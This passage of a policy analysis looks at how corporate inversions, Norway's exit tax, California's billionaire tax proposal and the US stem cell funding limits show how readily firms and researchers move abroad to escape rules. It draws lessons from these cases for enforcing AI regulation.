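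In December 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and added penalties for companies that inverted in the next ten years. The Business Roundtable's *A Competitive U.S. Tax System Supports Business Investment in America* (2025) counts 27 major tax-related inversions in the five years before the cut and none since. The group represents chief executives who wanted Congress to extend the 2017 law, and its comparison leaves out the Treasury rules, which the first Trump administration largely kept, as CFO Brew (2025) reports. Irish acquisitions began to fall two years before the lower rate took effect, which suggests that the rules were the main cause of the initial decline. Both the rules and the lower rate have been in force since 2018, so their effects cannot be separated using the count of inversions. Marples and Gravelle doubt that a lower rate alone could stop inversions,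 because it would have to match the lowest rate available anywhere, which may be zero.

### Do staff follow the registration?

Most inversions began as moves on paper. The St. Louis Fed's *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out* notes that American operations often stay where they are. Marples and Gravelle report that companies that moved their tax homes to Bermuda and the Cayman Islands typically kept their American headquarters and did not systematically move jobs or investment abroad.

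The longer-term evidence is less reassuring. Rao (2015), in *Corporate Inversions and Economic Performance*, found that inverted companies' share of employees and investment abroad rose by more than that of similar companies that had stayed American. Some of that increase would come immediately from merging with a foreign company and adding its staff to the total. But the foreign share was higher two or more years after the inversion than in the first year, so the growth continued after the merger. Rao calls the analysis observational, not causal, and companies that already planned to expand abroad may have been the keenest to invert. Still, a company that has moved its legal home has fewer reasons to open its next office in the country it left.

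### Profits, investment and jobs

A company can also move its profits without inverting, by setting the prices at which its subsidiaries trade with each other so that one in a low-tax country buys at low prices and sells at high ones. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimated the scale of this profit shifting by comparing companies' profits with their wage bills. In several low-tax countries, the subsidiaries of foreign multinationals were about ten times as profitable as local firms. If local firms earn $40 of profit for every $100 of wages and foreign subsidiaries earn $400, the method treats the extra $360 as profit shifted from elsewhere.

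Tørsløv and colleagues conclude that multinationals shift 36 per cent of their profits to tax havens, counting only profits from outside the parent's country. American multinationals shift twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings. The EU Tax Observatory's *The missing profits of nations*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that multinationals are less profitable than local firms outside the havens, while local firms are about equally profitable in both places. This suggests that multinationals' high profits in havens are not simply the result of being better businesses.

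The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours lower taxes, objected that a draft of the study confused legal competition between countries with evasion. That objection is more about blame than about where companies report their profits. A stronger reason for caution is that the method counts the whole gap as profit shifting, when some of it may come from subsidiaries that earn a lot with few workers.

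Real investment also responds to tax. In 2003 the economists Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen reviewed 25 studies and found that foreign investment fell by a median of 3.3 per cent for each percentage point added to a country's tax rate. Raising the rate from 25 to 30 per cent would then reduce a country's foreign investment by about a sixth. However, official statistics count takeovers as well as new factories as foreign investment. The Irish acquisitions of 2015 were foreign investment in the United States by that definition, though many of the buyers had recently been American companies.

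Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh avoided that problem by counting plants and employees. Their 2019 study used American census records from 1977 to 2011 to compare what multistate companies did in a state that changed its tax with what they did elsewhere at the same time. For companies that pay corporate income tax, they estimated a short-run elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 for both jobs and the number of plants. Changes in personal income tax had no effect on these companies, but did affect businesses whose owners pay personal tax on the profits. This is good evidence that the tax caused the changes, since a general downturn in a state would have hit both groups.

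About half the effect came from companies moving activity to other states where they operated, and the rest was a real reduction in activity. In carbon policy terms, leakage within these companies was only about 50 per cent, even though they could move work without crossing a national border. The estimate leaves out any business that rival companies gained in other states, so total leakage may have been higher.

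### The global minimum tax

Ownership tests stop a company from changing its nationality too easily. The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed in principle in 2021, takes a different approach and reduces what the company gains by moving. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. For each country where the group operates, it compares the group's tax there with its profit there. If the rate is below 15 per cent, the group owes a top-up:

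top-up = (15% − rate paid) × (profit − allowance for staff and equipment)

The allowance will eventually fall to 5 per cent of the group's payroll and tangible assets in the country. Suppose a group based in a country with a 25 per cent tax books €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Without the minimum tax, it saves €20 million. If the profit sits in a shell company with no staff or buildings, the top-up is 10 per cent of €100 million, so the saving falls to €10 million. If the group instead has €600 million of payroll and equipment there, the allowance exempts €30 million of the profit. The top-up is then 10 per cent of the remaining €70 million, or €7 million, and the saving is €13 million. The minimum tax therefore cuts the saving by half for the shell company and by 35 per cent for the group with real operations.

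The low-tax country has the first right to charge the top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country collects it. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may raise the group's taxes. A low-tax country that refuses to take part therefore loses the revenue to other countries.

This has already changed the rates tax havens offer. Ireland raised its rate for large groups from 12.5 to 15 per cent in 2024. Bermuda, where the first wave of inverted companies went because it had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals in 2025. There is much less evidence on how companies have responded, because the tax took effect in the first countries only in 2024 and the first returns were not due until mid-2026.

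After the Trump administration objected to foreign governments taxing the profits of American companies, the countries in the agreement exempted groups with an American parent from the second and third ways of collecting the top-up in January 2026. These groups still pay the top-up where the low-tax country charges it itself, and the United States has its own minimum tax on their foreign income. But the American tax is calculated on foreign income as a whole, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another. Where a low-tax country does not charge the top-up, two groups with the same staff and the same profits can now owe different amounts because one has its parent in Delaware and the other in Germany. The exemption gives companies a new reason to have an American parent.

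### Registration and AI rules

If an AI safety law applied only to companies registered in the United States, a company could try to escape it by moving its registration abroad, as Pfizer tried to do to escape US tax. Congress could copy the ownership test from tax law, which would be hard for the largest companies to get around. A company worth $600 billion would need to merge with a foreign partner worth more than $150 billion to bring its shareholders' stake in the merged company below 80 per cent. But the test does not cover a company whose founders register it abroad from the start. The Treasury also took until 2016 to close gaps in the 2004 tax law.

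Where a company is managed is also evidence of where it belongs. Several bills in Congress, and President Biden's 2022 budget, proposed treating a merged company as American if its management was mainly in the United States. Under that test, running Pfizer plc from New York could have kept it American, however much of it Pfizer's shareholders owned.

The American tax on profits earned in the United States survived every inversion. Companies could erode it with loans between subsidiaries, because profit can be moved on paper. Researchers, data centres and customers are harder to move that way. A rule tied to them would still bind a laboratory after a change of parent company, and the laboratory could escape only by moving the work or giving up the sales. Some companies would leave, as some plants did in Giroud and Rauh's study. A real departure harms a country more than a change of legal address,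 but fewer companies can afford one.

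## Wealth taxes and exit taxes in Norway and California

In 2022, some of Norway's richest people moved to Switzerland while their companies stayed in Norway, the reverse of a corporate inversion, in which a company moves its legal home but its people stay. The government responded by tightening its exit tax, which a country charges people or companies that leave, usually on gains on assets they have not sold. A 2026 proposal in California took a different approach to departing billionaires: it would tax everyone worth over $1 billion who had lived in the state on a date before the vote. In both cases, the people affected hold most of their wealth in shares, as AI founders do.

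### Norway's richest residents leave

Norway has taxed wealth since 1892. The Local reports that the centre-left government in power since 2021 raised the rate from 0.85 to 1 per cent a year, and to 1.1 per cent for the very rich, and increased taxes on dividends. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025), the 1.1 per cent rate has applied since 2022 and now covers wealth above 20.7 million kroner (about $2 million). The tax counts shares at 80 per cent of their value.

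The tax falls hardest on founders, who owe it whether or not their company makes money. Fredrik Haga had most of his wealth in Dune, a fast-growing company that was still making losses and could not pay a dividend. "I either have to take money out of the company or move," he told Swissinfo (2022). Owners of profitable companies also need to withdraw more than the tax bill, because Norway taxes dividends at about 38 per cent. To pay a wealth tax bill of 1 million kroner, an owner has to draw 1.6 million.

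Norway lost 261 residents with more than 10 million kroner in 2022 and 254 in 2023, more than double the usual number, according to figures from Civita, a conservative think tank, cited by BNN Bloomberg. Emigration hardly changed among people with less, according to Civita's *Store formuer flytter ut av Norge* (2025). Fortune (2024) counted 82 especially rich people who left in those two years, with a combined fortune of about 46 billion kroner ($4.3 billion). More than 70 of them went to Switzerland.

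The Norwegian Ministry of Finance gave parliament totals, in billions of kroner, for everyone who left Norway and received an exit tax assessment (*Svar på spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse nr. 1236*, 2025).

| Year of assessment | Unrealised gains | Taxable wealth the year before leaving | Tax paid the year before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| 2022 | 134.4 | 36.1 | 0.81 |
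| 2023 | 42.1 | 16.4 | 0.39 |

The gains exceed the taxable wealth because Norway's wealth tax values shares in unlisted companies largely by the recorded value of their assets, which can be far below what a buyer would pay for the shares.

Wealthy Norwegians who move to Switzerland still face a wealth tax. Ma (2026), in *One of the world's richest countries has taxed personal wealth*, puts the effective rate in Zurich at 0.7 per cent for someone with $1 billion. But Switzerland does not tax capital gains as Norway does. For an owner with billions of kroner of unrealised gains, that could save far more than a few tenths of a per cent off the wealth tax.

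### How the exit tax works

Norway has had an exit tax on individuals since 2007, but until 2022 the government cancelled the bill if the owner kept the shares for five years after leaving. An owner could move to Switzerland, wait out the five years and sell without paying Norwegian tax on the gain. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Response to the request for information on the Norwegian exit tax rules* (2025) reports that the authorities assessed about 50 billion kroner of exit tax between 2012 and 2022 and collected about 50 million (0.1%).

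The government ended the five-year rule on 29 November 2022, after most of that year's rich emigrants had gone. A question to Norway's parliament cites newspaper figures that put the tax liabilities of people who left that year at more than 40 billion kroner. Those who left under the old rule can sell free of Norwegian tax from 2027. Næss (2025), in *Listen to the tax refugees, bring them home*, suggests attracting them back before then, even by exempting them from wealth tax for life, because about 50 billion kroner is at stake.

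After 2022, people leaving Norway could still postpone paying the exit tax indefinitely and empty their companies through dividends in the meantime, until Parliament closed both gaps in 2024. Norway now taxes people who leave as if they had sold their shares the day before they left. The rules cover shares, stock options, equity funds and similar assets, wherever the company is registered. The first 3 million kroner of gains (about $290,000) is tax-free, and the rate on the rest is 37.84 per cent, the same rate residents pay when they sell. People who moved to Norway as adults owe tax only on the growth in value since they arrived.

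Suppose a founder put 1 million kroner into a company, has never sold a share, and moves to Sweden when the stake is worth 104 million. Leaving aside a small deduction that Norway allows for a risk-free return, the calculation is

exit tax = 37.84% × (104 − 1 − 3) million = 37.84 million kroner

The founder has three ways to pay:

- the whole amount in the year after leaving
- twelve yearly instalments of about 3.15 million, without interest
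- the whole amount after twelve years, with interest

At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the twelve instalments are worth about 31 million kroner on the day the first is due, so paying in instalments cuts the real cost by almost a fifth. The tax authority can ask for security if it sees a real risk of not getting paid, but it must accept the shares as security. If the company pays the founder a dividend of 10 million kroner, 7 million of the exit tax falls due.

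If a founder returns within twelve years and still owns the shares, Norway refunds the instalments with interest and cancels the rest of the bill. But it keeps any exit tax paid out of dividends, because otherwise people could take the company's money out while abroad, come home, and sell the shares at a lower price with little gain left to tax. A founder who stays abroad still owes the full 37.84 million even if the company fails.

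The exit tax removes the advantage of selling abroad, because someone who stayed in Norway and sold would pay the same rate on the gain. It also costs owners who never meant to sell, because it sets a due date for a tax they might otherwise never have owed. But it does not remove the other reasons to leave. With a listed stake worth 104 million kroner, the founder avoids about 880,000 kroner a year in wealth tax by leaving. Norway also gets nothing from gains that arise after the move, so a founder who expects the company to grow a hundredfold does best to leave while the shares are worth very little.

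Enforcement relies heavily on emigrants reporting themselves. The ministry acknowledges that the tax authority has few ways to find out on its own that someone has moved their tax residence. In 2024 the authority gained 15 years to assess cases it had missed.

### European and American rules

Norway is in the EU's single market but not the EU, and normally has to follow the European Court of Justice on free movement. The court regards any exit tax as a restriction on free movement that a government must justify. In 2004 it rejected a French exit tax because it also applied to people who had not left to avoid tax. Two years later it accepted in principle a Dutch exit tax that let emigrants wait to pay until they sold their assets, since a country may tax gains that arose while the owner lived there.

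The court has since treated calculating the tax and collecting it as separate matters. A country may set the bill on the day of departure and need not reduce it if the shares later fall in value, but it may not demand all the money at once. In cases about companies, the court accepted payment spread over five or ten years, and in a 2016 judgment against Portugal it applied the same principles to individuals.

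A 2019 case about a move from Germany to Switzerland complicates this, because the court remarked that paying the tax in instalments burdens an emigrant more than waiting for a sale does. The Norwegian ministry argues that this was a side remark and depended on a separate treaty between the EU and Switzerland. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2025), which enforces the single market rules in Norway, closed one complaint about the exit tax. In a separate case, it sent the government further questions in *Request for information Norwegian exit tax rules for natural persons* (2025), which led to the ministry's letter.

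The American exit tax, section 877A of the tax code, dates from 2008. It applies to people who give up their citizenship, or who give up permanent residence after holding it in at least 8 of the previous 15 years. They owe the tax if they are worth $2 million or more, have paid income tax averaging a little over $200,000 a year, or cannot certify that they complied with tax law for five years. Citizens do not trigger the tax by moving abroad, because the United States taxes them wherever they live.

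The law then treats nearly everything they own, not only shares, as if they had sold it the day before, and exempts roughly the first $900,000 of gains. At the 20 per cent federal rate, a founder with a $10 million gain, about the same as in the Norwegian example, would owe around $1.8 million before any surtax. Americans can postpone payment until they sell, which is more generous than Norway's twelve years, but they must pay interest and provide security, and they still owe the tax if they move back.

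### California's Proposition 40

In October 2025 a coalition of labour unions proposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the net worth of California's billionaires, with most of the money going to health care. The measure, which became Proposition 40, needed voters' approval in November 2026 but applied to billionaires resident in the state on 1 January 2026. According to the state Legislative Analyst's Office's official assessment, *Proposition 40* (2026), taxpayers could have spread the payments over five years at an extra cost, and the tax generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts.

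A wealth tax based on residence at a date already past works like an exit tax, because people can no longer avoid it by leaving. Someone with $20 billion who left California in March 2026 would still have owed $1 billion if the measure had passed. The comparison is only partial, because the measure would also have taxed people who stayed, and it would have taxed people's whole fortunes, including wealth they had built up before they came to California. Some of the richest people in the state left during the eleven weeks between the measure's announcement and its residence date.

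Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had started moving out of California before 1 January, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an essay by economists at Stanford's conservative Hoover Institution, lists six publicly confirmed departures in those weeks. The six held nearly 30 per cent of the wealth the tax would have covered. Google's headquarters stayed in California, just as the Norwegian companies stayed in Norway.

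Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a move to Florida in February 2026, after the tax's cutoff date. In October, Meta disclosed that he had agreed to stay in California for eight years unless circumstances changed materially. In exchange, he received non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax while keeping control of the company. Zuckerberg is far richer than Haga, but both had difficulty paying a tax on shares without giving up part of their companies.

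Revenue estimates differed by a factor of three. The union behind the measure expected about $100 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected "tens of billions of dollars", followed by a loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax as billionaires left or found other ways to pay less. The Hoover economists first estimated $40 billion and later $30 billion. They concluded that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off, because it would permanently lose the departing billionaires' income tax.

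The size of that loss depends on a standard formula for the present value of a permanent stream of payments:

value of the loss = yearly loss ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If the state loses $2 billion a year and the discount rate is three percentage points above the growth rate, the loss is worth about $67 billion today, more than twice the $30 billion that the tax would raise. If it loses $1 billion a year, the loss is worth $33 billion and the measure roughly breaks even. So the dispute is mostly about how many billionaires leave because of the tax and whether they come back. David Gamage, a law professor who helped draft the measure, objected that the Hoover team assumed a one-time tax would make billionaires leave permanently (CPA Practice Advisor, *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*). The Hoover team replies that the measure would also have removed a limit on wealth taxes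 from the state constitution, so billionaires had reason to expect another tax.

Both sides have a point, but the Hoover total is a poor guide to the choice voters faced in November. The income tax lost from people who had already left was a reason to vote no only if defeating the measure would have brought them back.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9 to 47.1 per cent. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that the main committee against it raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin, who had also moved away. The same committee backed a rival measure, Proposition 42, which passed with just over 51 per cent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Except in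 a declared emergency, it also bans retroactive taxes, which rules out a residence date like the one in Proposition 40. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) points out that it also stops the many Democratic leaders who disliked Proposition 40 but favoured taxing the rich from considering a better-written version.

### How readily the very rich move

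The best evidence from Scandinavia comes from *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2026). Using government records, the paper finds that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. That is a large tax increase, since it takes a fifth of the return on a fortune that earns 5 per cent a year. Firms do worse when their owners leave, but the wider effects are small, with employment falling by 0.02 per cent and the value of the economy's output by 0.10 per cent.

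By that estimate, Norway's quarter-point increase in its top wealth tax rate should have driven out about half a per cent of the wealthy, but the actual response was larger. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, found that the share of affected households leaving rose from 0.2 per cent a year to more than 2 per cent in the year of the reform. The wealth tax was probably not the only cause, because the dividend tax rose at about the same time and the five-year rule still let emigrants escape tax on their gains.

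The economist Marius Ring reached a more reassuring conclusion in an October 2026 working paper, whose abstract Heidelberger (2026) quotes in *Norway’s Wealth Taxes Drive a Few Rich People Away*. Ring estimates that at most 100 people left because of the Norwegian reforms, nearly all of them from the richest 0.1 per cent. That is compatible with Blandhol's figure, since the richest 0.1 per cent of Norwegian adults number fewer than 5,000. Wealth tax revenue rose by 71.5 per cent between 2021 and 2024, and would have risen by 75 per cent without emigration, so Norway lost less than a twentieth of the increase.

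Blandhol and Ring disagree more about the companies of owners who left. Blandhol found that these companies' revenue fell by 12.6 per cent compared with firms whose owners stayed, while Ring found that they did not reduce investment. Both could be right, because a firm can sell less for a while without cutting investment. Ring's figures also cover only the first few years.

Ring found that the departures were mostly confined to 2022 and 2023. The stricter exit tax may have deterred later departures, or the people who most wanted to leave may have all gone at around the same time. However, Elmelund (2026), in *Slår alarm*, reported in August that more and more wealthy Norwegians were moving to Switzerland.

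In 2017, Britain took a tax break on foreign income away from wealthy foreigners who had lived there for many years. Using tax records, Arun Advani, David Burgherr and Andy Summers found that few of them left, and in 2022 the three economists predicted that abolishing the tax break altogether would drive away fewer than 100 people. When the government abolished it in 2025, Henley & Partners, a firm that advises rich people on relocation, forecast that 16,500 millionaires would leave Britain that year. That figure covers departures for any reason and draws partly on LinkedIn profiles, so it is weak evidence of the tax's effect.

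American studies find that people with high incomes seldom move, but that billionaires are more willing to do so. Cristobal Young and colleagues examined the tax returns of everyone who earned at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. About 2.4 per cent of them changed state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population. When California raised its top income tax rates by up to three percentage points in 2012, Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that an extra 0.8 per cent of the people in the new top bracket left the state the following year. Rauh is also one of the Hoover economists who studied Proposition 40.

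Moretti and Wilson, who found that star scientists respond clearly to state income taxes, also studied the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list. A 2001 change in federal law suddenly made the estate tax on their fortunes depend on the state where they lived. The number living in states with an estate tax then fell by 35 per cent relative to other states. Most states would still gain more from the tax than they lost in income tax, but California was an exception because it taxes income so heavily. These moves were within the country and could save a billionaire's heirs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the response is probably close to the largest that a tax could cause.

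### Exit taxes as a support for AI controls

If a government restricts AI work and worries that founders will leave, an exit tax would reach them better than most taxes, because they tend to hold large stakes they have never sold. But they would owe this tax anyway when they sold. Countries in the European single market must let them spread the payments, and Norway's version costs the founder in the example about 31 million kroner in today's money, out of a stake of 104 million. A founder determined to continue banned research elsewhere could pay that or find a foreign investor to pay it. A government outside the single market could demand the money at once, which would be a stronger restraint but might force founders to sell shares and lose control of their companies.

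Most researchers would owe little or nothing in exit tax. The Norwegian ministry says that the allowance of 3 million kroner spares most people who leave, and a salaried researcher with savings in the bank has no gain to tax. An employee who sold shares last year has already paid tax on the gain. American citizens can move to a laboratory in London or Singapore without owing the US exit tax as long as they keep their citizenship, and foreigners on temporary work visas can also leave without owing it.

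An exit tax also fails to cover what a government would most want to keep. It applies to the value of someone's shares on the day they left, not to anything they earn or build afterwards. A researcher's knowledge of how to train a model has no purchase price or market value, so there is no gain to calculate. Norway's exit tax for companies, payable over at most seven years, comes closer because it could in principle apply to model weights and patents transferred abroad, but the authorities would have to value a model that nobody had ever sold.

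California's experience suggests a more useful device for a rule aimed at existing companies, which is to base coverage on a date before the rule is announced. The six billionaires left during the eleven weeks between the proposal and the residence date. If the unions had chosen a date in September 2025, moving would have saved the six nothing, provided the measure passed and survived a court challenge. A government could likewise apply a licensing rule to every company that was training frontier models at home before it published the plan. It would still need a way to enforce the rule against companies that left, such as through their remaining assets or their sales in the country.

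Exit taxes may also discourage people from coming, so a country that depends on foreign researchers has to weigh the ones it deters against any it keeps. Haga, the Dune founder, accused Norway of building "its very own Berlin Tax Wall" instead of attracting talent, according to The Daily Economy's *How Billionaires Became an Endangered Species in Norway*. The law firm Schjødt notes in *The final Norwegian National Budget for 2025* that the rules make no exception for short-term residents. Norway has softened this by excluding gains from before a person's arrival, and the ministry says it chose the allowance partly to help companies recruit abroad.

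Ring found no significant fall in the number of founders or inventors arriving. But Norway's exit tax has been strict only since 2024, and few people think about leaving when they choose a country. An AI researcher who receives shares that could multiply in value within two years has more reason to do so. Foreign inventors also responded far more strongly to income tax than domestic inventors did, so newcomers are likely to react first if a country makes leaving expensive.

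## American limits on embryonic stem cell research, 2001 to 2009

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells on ethical grounds. Unlike a tax, which makes a country less attractive to researchers without restricting their work, this policy restricted a line of research. Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries continued to support the work, so American scientists who objected to the limits could move abroad.

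### The cells and the rule

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old. They can multiply in a laboratory dish and develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to replace cells that patients lose to Parkinson's disease or type 1 diabetes. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Extracting the cells typically destroys the embryo, so many people who regard an embryo as a human life oppose the research.

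Extracted cells can grow into a "line" that laboratories share for years, and American policy distinguished between making a line and using one. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so the biotechnology company Geron paid for Thomson's work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most basic medical research at American universities. In August 2000, under President Clinton, it offered to pay for studies of lines that others had made with private money. The Bush administration stopped the agency from reviewing applications in April 2001. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research only on lines that already existed.

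Scientists could still make and study new lines with private or state money, unless state law prevented it. But those who also received federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. Bush had said more than 60 lines would qualify for federal funding. Five years later, Levine (2006) counted 21 in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments.

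### Who left

In the best-known departure, Roger Pedersen announced in July 2001 that he would leave the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that American scientists feared others would follow.

Pedersen had made up his mind before Bush announced the rule. According to Vaughan (2012), he had applied for a grant under the Clinton guidelines, and the NIH telephoned in early 2001 to say it was ending his application. All his stem cell funding at the time came from Geron and a University of California grant that matched Geron's contribution, and he worried that the company would lose interest.

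A year after Pedersen arrived in Britain, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) found that there had been "no stampede" to follow him there. Manier (2007), in *A refreshing change of climate*, likewise concluded that the policy had driven away little American talent. Pedersen had taken a pay cut of about half, which most American scientists would have found difficult, and he often had to compete with Harvard and Californian universities for recruits.

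The addresses on scientists' publications support this. Among human embryonic stem cell researchers who moved to another city, the share who left the United States rose in 2003 and soon fell back. The rise was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

To find people who might leave, Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists in late 2005 and, a few months later, 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his main results for heads of laboratories. Those who worked on stem cells were 1.6 times as likely as those in the other fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. The offers came disproportionately from countries and states with permissive rules.

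Receiving a job offer does not mean a scientist left, and universities recruit heavily in any fashionable field. That may explain why stem cell scientists received more offers overall, but it is a less convincing explanation for the much larger gap in foreign offers. Part of that gap may reflect the scientists' backgrounds, since 35 per cent of the stem cell laboratory heads were born abroad, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The survey also left out anyone who had already emigrated.

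The rule also reduced research by scientists who stayed in the United States. Young scientists told Pedersen they had chosen less controversial fields because this one looked so uncertain. He called this an "invisible brain drain". Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his effort because of the time and resources it took, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. No foreign laboratory gained a researcher in these cases, although foreign scientists may have made the discoveries instead.

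### How far American research fell behind

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 original studies that had used or derived human embryonic stem cells, published between November 1998 and the end of 2004. The American share of each year's papers fell from about a third in 2002 to a quarter in 2004. *Stem Cell Spin*, in The New Atlantis, objected that the 2002 figure rested on only ten papers, three of them American, and that American output had grown every year.

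Other details in the study make the fall look less alarming. Of the 74 institutions that published their first paper on the cells in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American, so new laboratories were still entering the field. Only 19 of the 132 papers involved lines the NIH had not approved. Foreign scientists, who could use any line their own laws allowed, also relied heavily on Thomson's lines.

A falling share does not prove that the rule was responsible, because research was spreading to more countries anyway. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, therefore compared the field with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists in the United States had pioneered it in the same year, and the government had not restricted it. The three economists took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted the later papers that cited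 them each year until 2007. Their statistical model adjusts for the age of each founding paper, but the central comparison is

relative American output = (American ÷ foreign follow-up papers on stem cells) ÷ (American ÷ foreign follow-up papers on RNA interference)

A value of 1 means that American scientists were as strong in stem cells as in the comparison field.

| Period | Relative American output | Shortfall |
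|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.49 | 51 per cent |
| 2002 to 2003 | 0.41 | 59 per cent |
| 2004 to 2007 | 0.71 | 29 per cent |

By 2007 the value was 0.79, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The recovery may have been complete, or a gap of about a fifth may have remained.

The August rule cannot explain most of the fall in 2001, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the presidential election may have discouraged scientists, as it did Pedersen. A country may therefore lose research during a long debate over a restriction, before the government imposes one.

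These figures cannot give a leakage rate. A value of 0.41 could mean that Americans wrote 59 per cent fewer papers than expected while foreign output stayed at its expected level, in which case nothing leaked abroad. It could also mean that American output held steady while foreign output rose to 2.4 times its expected level.

### How American scientists recovered

The 25 leading American research universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Leading universities could raise private money more easily. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donations for it by 2006.

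Collaboration with foreign laboratories also helped American researchers, who could leave the restricted part of a project to a partner in Britain or Israel without emigrating. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but kept pace afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on American output over the whole decade. They examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and credited each to every country where an author worked. The United States contributed to 34 per cent of them, compared with 29 per cent of papers on other stem cells and 34 per cent on RNA interference. This finding is fairly easy to reconcile with the earlier results, because scientists published few papers on human embryonic stem cells before 2004, so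 the poor early years barely affect the decade's total.

The same study shows more lasting effects on particular kinds of work. Vakili and colleagues, citing Moon and Cho, report that the American share of studies deriving new lines did fall, although such studies were less than a tenth of all papers. Israel and Singapore, small countries with permissive laws, each contributed to 4 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 1 per cent in the comparison fields. China had a smaller share of this field than of the others, despite its permissive policy.

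### Proposition 71

Vaughan describes the fear of losing more scientists like Pedersen as a driving force behind Proposition 71, which California's voters approved in November 2004 by 59 to 41 per cent. The measure committed the state to spending $3 billion, raised through bonds, on stem cell research over ten years. Lawsuits held up the bonds, and the institute that ran the programme did not award its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006.

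California's promise of funding attracted scientists before the money arrived. In Levine's survey, 34 per cent of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11 per cent for other biomedical researchers. Of the scientists who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to, 89 per cent ranked California among the three states where they would most like to work, a share 42 percentage points higher than among researchers in other fields. The state's climate and universities therefore cannot fully explain its appeal.

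Among human embryonic stem cell researchers outside California who changed city, the share going to California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006, then fell to about 7 per cent. Researchers already in California also became less likely to leave.

The gains came partly from other states' losses. Heads of stem cell laboratories in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after Levine controlled for other differences. California produced 30 per cent of American papers in the field and Massachusetts 12 per cent. From about 2007, output grew in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never funded it.

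Replacing federal money in this way preserved American research but raised the cost of each experiment. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supported the research, calculated that 86 per cent of state stem cell funding went on buildings, equipment and training. California alone was to spend $273 million on buildings constructed without federal money.

### After the reversal in 2009

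On 9 March 2009 President Obama opened federal funding to research on newer stem cell lines, and the NIH approved the first of them that December. Congress kept its ban on paying for the destruction of embryos. A legal challenge then put the funding in doubt until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to JD Supra.

Most of the recovery in American output came before the reversal. Few scientists had left, so few could return. Pedersen was still at Cambridge in 2012, when he spent a sabbatical year at Stanford. By then Japanese scientists had also learned to turn adult cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, which makes the effect of the reversal hard to measure.

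### What carries over to AI

Whether the rule succeeded depends on Bush's aim. If he wanted to keep federal money from encouraging the destruction of more embryos, the rule did that regardless of what scientists did with other money or in other countries. If he wanted to slow the research, it worked for about three years, mainly in the United States. The aim of a limit on frontier AI development would normally be closer to the second.

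The rule only withheld public money, which gave scientists less reason to leave than a ban would have, so the small number of departures is weak evidence that few would leave under a ban. But a ban would also have stopped Harvard's donors and California's voters from funding the research, so it would probably have reduced research at home by more. Countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained by law or culture, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, contributed to 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent on other stem cells, and the shortfall lasted all decade. Withholding public money would have little effect on frontier AI, which private investors largely pay for.

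Stem cell laboratories were also small and cheap. Pedersen started his Cambridge team with £1 million from Britain's Medical Research Council, and a few large donations could replace a university's federal grants. Training a frontier AI model takes far more money and thousands of scarce chips, which a foreign university or donor could not easily supply. For this reason, less AI work should move abroad than the stem cell case suggests. The exception is algorithm research that needs few chips, which a small group could restart elsewhere about as easily as Pedersen did.

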